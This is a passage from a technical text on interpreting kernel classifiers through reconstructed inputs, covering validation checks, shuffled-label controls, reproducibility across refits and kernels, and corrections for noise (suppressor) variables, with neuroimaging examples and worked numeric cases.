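A reconstructed digit or brain shape, unlike an activation vector, can be judged by eye, so it is easy to read too much into one. Suppose a researcher applies Golland's method to the hippocampus and the deformation suggests that patients have a thinner tail. The researcher could draw three different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

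| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This classifier's score moves toward "patient" when the tail gets thinner. | Checks against the decision function f |
| Accurate classifiers for these data generally behave this way. | Refitting on other samples and with other kernels |
| Patients have thinner tails than controls. | A comparison of the shapes themselves |

The first claim can be true without the others, for instance if the classifier has overfitted. The third can be true without the first, because a classifier may use only the front of the hippocampus, not the tail, to separate the groups.

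### Checking the picture against the classifier

The first claim is the easiest to test, because the user can compute f for any input. For a reconstructed input z, these checks go from least to most work:

1. Compute f(z). Its sign should match the class that z is meant to represent, and its size should be within the range of the training inputs' scores.
2. Report the captured fraction along with ‖w‖², so that readers can work out how much of the classifier z leaves out.
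3. Restart the search from other inputs in both classes, and keep every distinct result that scores about as well.
4. Retrain with a wider and a narrower bandwidth that give about the same accuracy on new data, and reconstruct again.
5. Shuffle the labels, retrain and reconstruct again, many times if possible.

The first check catches reconstructions that have switched class, even when they look convincing. The third check doesn't apply to the closed form or the decoder because neither uses a starting point, but the user can compare their output with the result of a search.

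The fourth check separates the effects of the kernel from how the model labels inputs. In the two-point example, every bandwidth gives the same labels, but the best input moves from 1.2 to 10 as c grows from 2 to 200. That input's distance from the boundary therefore depends on the kernel, not on how the model labels inputs.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the inputs but leaves the inputs unchanged. If a feature appears just as often in pictures from classifiers trained on shuffled labels, it comes from the data or the reconstruction method. The user has to compare the pictures directly, because the captured fraction may not change. In the classifier with one positive and nine negative support vectors, all with similarity 0 to one another, the positive input captures 90% of ‖w‖². Any of the other nine would capture the same fraction if it had the positive label instead. Each of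 these pictures represents its own classifier well, although none of the classifiers has learned anything that applies to new inputs.

After these checks, the user can turn the picture into a prediction about f and test it on real inputs. In the four-point example, a search might return an input near (1, 1), which suggests that f classifies inputs with a high x₁ as positive. Testing the four points would show that this is true only when x₂ is positive.

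### Why a realistic picture can mislead

Any method trained on real digits, like the adversarial networks, tends to return digits regardless of what the classifier learned. A method that always returned one of its training images would produce realistic pictures even from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

A more realistic input can also match w less well. In the idealized classifier with 50 similar support vectors per class, the best training input captures 25.5% of ‖w‖², while an input close to the class average captures about 50%. If the inputs were images of digits, the training image would look sharper than the near-average one but describe w less well.

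A realistic picture contains parts that don't affect the score. Suppose a classifier tells 8s from 3s by the strokes that close the loops on the left. A method that can only produce whole digits will return a complete 8, which doesn't show the user which strokes matter. The user can test this by erasing different strokes from several new 8s and computing the score f each time. If the score changes much only when the user erases the left-hand strokes, that is evidence that the classifier relies on them.

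### Refitting on resampled data

To test the second claim, the user refits the classifier on resampled data and repeats the whole reconstruction, including the choice of bandwidth. One option is the bootstrap, which draws as many inputs as the data set contains, with replacement. Each sample includes about 63% of the original inputs, and any two samples share about 40% of the originals. Because of this overlap, the pictures agree more than they would on entirely new data. Splitting the data in half avoids the overlap, but each classifier then trains on only half the data.

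The user also has to match the reconstructed inputs from different refits before averaging them. In the four-point example, one refit might return an input near (1, 1) and the next an input near (−1, −1). Their average is close to the origin, which represents neither class.

Rasmussen and colleagues measured this effect in their checkerboard experiment. They split six people into two groups of three in all ten possible ways, trained a classifier on each group and correlated the resulting maps. Maps of squared slopes had a reproducibility of 0.78 for one class and 0.76 for the other. Maps of signed slopes had a reproducibility of 0.36, presumably because positive and negative slopes canceled out. Grouping similar inputs before averaging the signed slopes raised this to between 0.53 and 0.61. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the kernel settings using the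 same splits.

In *Nonlinear denoising and analysis of neuroimages with kernel principal component analysis*, Rasmussen, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2012) applied the same kind of test to pre-images, using split halves to evaluate them as a way to denoise brain scans.

The most accurate classifier often doesn't have the most reproducible brain map. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012) found this in *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging* when they varied the regularization, the penalty that keeps a model simple. When they chose the penalty for accuracy alone, the maps could also miss known parts of brain networks.

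Choosing a classifier partly for the quality of its map can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) chose a classifier for each of 16 people in two ways, first by accuracy alone and then by both accuracy and map quality. The second method lowered accuracy by 0.04 on average and raised reproducibility by 0.15, which is probably worthwhile for someone who wants to interpret the map.

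More data also make importance estimates more reproducible. Tian and Zalesky reported in 2021 that the importance of individual brain connections for predicting behavior was poorly reproducible, but they had at most 400 participants. With 2,600 participants, *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) found fair to excellent agreement between halves of the data, with average coefficients of up to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

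The same problem occurs outside brain scans. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) tested popular interpretation methods on tables of data by making small random changes to the data or the algorithm. The interpretations were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. The study also found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretation, so users still need to refit an accurate classifier to check its interpretation.

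The comparison with shuffled labels is still necessary when reproducibility is high, because a method that returned the same picture for every classifier would be perfectly reproducible.

### Same data, different kernels

Refitting with the same kernel can't show which features come from that kernel. Golland compared linear, quadratic and Gaussian classifiers and found that their discriminative directions agreed where the data near the boundary were dense but differed elsewhere.

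A one-variable example shows how this happens. Suppose the training data are x = 0 with label −1 and x = 2 with label +1. All three kernels separate the two points.

| Kernel | Decision boundary | Label at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | Negative |
| Quadratic, (1 + xx′)² | 1.30 and −2.30 | Positive |
| Gaussian, c = 2 | 1 | Negative, with a score of −0.01 |

The three classifiers roughly agree between the training inputs. At x = −3 the quadratic classifier disagrees with the other two because its decision function, (x² + x)/3 − 1, rises on both sides. No training input is close enough to x = −3 to show which label is right. A reconstruction that relies on the quadratic classifier's second boundary would reflect the quadratic kernel rather than the data.

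Classifiers can agree on the labels but use the variables differently to produce them, as ORCA showed for classifiers with equal accuracy. The second claim is therefore strongest when the same feature appears with several kernels and in several samples.

### Variables that carry only noise

A feature that every good classifier relies on may still be unrelated to the classes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. An accurate classifier will use the second sensor to remove the disturbance from the first.

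Here is a version with four training inputs:

| Signal s | Disturbance d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The variable x₂ takes the same values in both classes, so it says nothing about the label by itself. A threshold on x₁ gets at most three of the four inputs right. The linear support vector machine gets all four right with

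f(x) = x₁ − x₂

which equals s. A picture of w would show x₂ as strongly as x₁. The nearest boundary point to (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5), so a counterfactual would also change both variables equally.

The noise variable can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the variables have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂, although x₂ has the same distribution in both classes. The large weight is not a training mistake, because adding x₂ lowers the error rate from 6.9% to 1.0% for normally distributed data.

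Their correction for a linear classifier replaces w with

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one variable and the score. In the four-input table, the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The covariance with x₁ is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1 and the covariance with x₂ is (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0, so a = (1, 0). In the other example, the correction turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0).

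Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors, in which a strong disturbance partly overlapped a weak signal. The original weights of three versions of logistic regression had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true signal pattern. After the correction, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

In the same simulation, the classifiers put large weights on an area that contained only the disturbance. These weights were so stable across data sets that a statistical test would have found them significant. Resampling therefore can't rule out that a heavily weighted variable contains only noise, and evidence for the second claim doesn't establish the third.

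The corrected weights may add little to a much simpler analysis. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, they are proportional to the covariance between each variable and the label, which a user can compute without training a classifier. In the simulation, this covariance recovered the pattern about as well as the corrected weights did. In the hippocampus example, a user can do the corresponding check by measuring tail thickness in the two groups. If it doesn't differ between them, the classifier may be using it to cancel normal variation elsewhere in the shape.

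### Whether weight on a noise variable is an error

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) argues that many popular explanation methods, including gradients, Shapley values and counterfactuals, are unreliable because they give importance to noise variables. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to interpret a reading. An expert who sees a large weight on age might wrongly reject a good model.

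Whether the weight on x₂ is an error depends on what the explanation claims. At (1, 2), lowering x₂ alone to 0 changes the score from −1 to 1, so an explanation that left out x₂ would be wrong about this classifier. If the disturbance changes, however, both sensors change together and the score stays the same. The model therefore uses x₂ in the sense that changing x₂ alone changes the score, but the score contains no information about the disturbance.

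Faithfulness tests, which check how accurately an explanation describes the model, address only the first claim. Pixel flipping, for example, works much like the variable-removal test by Bley and colleagues. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that pixel flipping also treats a noise variable as important. An explanation can therefore pass this test and still mislead someone who wants to know how the classes differ.

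Haufe and colleagues recommend stating which conclusion an explanation method is meant to support and testing the method on data where the correct answer is known. A user can do this for a pre-image method by adding a known difference to one class, retraining the classifier and checking whether the difference appears in the reconstruction. Repeating the test with an added noise variable shows whether the method also displays features that don't differ between the classes.

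### Corrections for kernel classifiers

Nonlinear models have the same problem, but Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula for the correction only in special cases. A practical substitute is the covariance of each variable with the kernel model's score, which *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes for kernel ridge regression on brain connections. This covariance misses interactions, so it is 0 for both variables in the four-point example.

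Another option is to apply the correction in feature space, where the classifier is linear. This is a derivation from the formula of Haufe and colleagues, not a method they tested. With n training inputs and an average score of f̄, the corrected vector is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄) φ(xᵢ)

The corrected vector is again a weighted sum of images, so every pre-image method works on it. In the four-point example it equals 2w, so the correction keeps the interaction. For the four inputs with the disturbance and a linear kernel, the correction gives (1, 0), as before.

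With more flexible kernels, the noise variable x₂ can reappear as part of a product. For the same four inputs, the average of x₁²x₂ is 8 in the positive class and −8 in the negative class. A cubic kernel includes this product, so its corrected vector still involves x₂. This is correct, because the combination of x₁ and x₂ differs between the classes.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, instead correct the explanation of one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

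1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input.
2. Give each training input a weight that falls with its distance from that input.
3. Compute the weighted covariance of each variable with the linear approximation.

They illustrate it with a disturbed version of the four-point problem. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the three variables are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best decision function is

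f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

which a quadratic kernel can represent. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). Where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, this is (−1, 1, 2), so the noise variable has the largest weight.

Gjølbye and colleagues derive a corrected weight of exactly 0 for the noise variable x₃ using the covariances of the whole data set, but weighting the data by distance changes those covariances. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the weights fall off as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). The corrected explanation is then proportional to (−1, 1, 1), which still gives x₃ as much weight as the other variables. In a very small neighborhood, the weighted data vary equally in all directions, so the correction has no effect. The correction reduces the weight on x₃ to zero only when the neighborhood is very wide. In their simulation that weight was almost zero, so the neighborhood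 was probably wide.

They also compared PatternLocal with other methods on neural networks that classified 64 × 64 pixel images of simple shapes. PatternLocal located the shapes best when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated against uncorrelated noise. When the noise was correlated between nearby pixels, two standard edge-detection filters did as well or better on the moving shapes. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned all the methods using images for which they knew the correct answer, which a user with real data usually can't do.

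The edge filters never use the classifier, so they can't explain what it learned. Their success shows that this benchmark measures how well a method finds the difference between the classes, so doing well on it is evidence for the third claim but not for the first.
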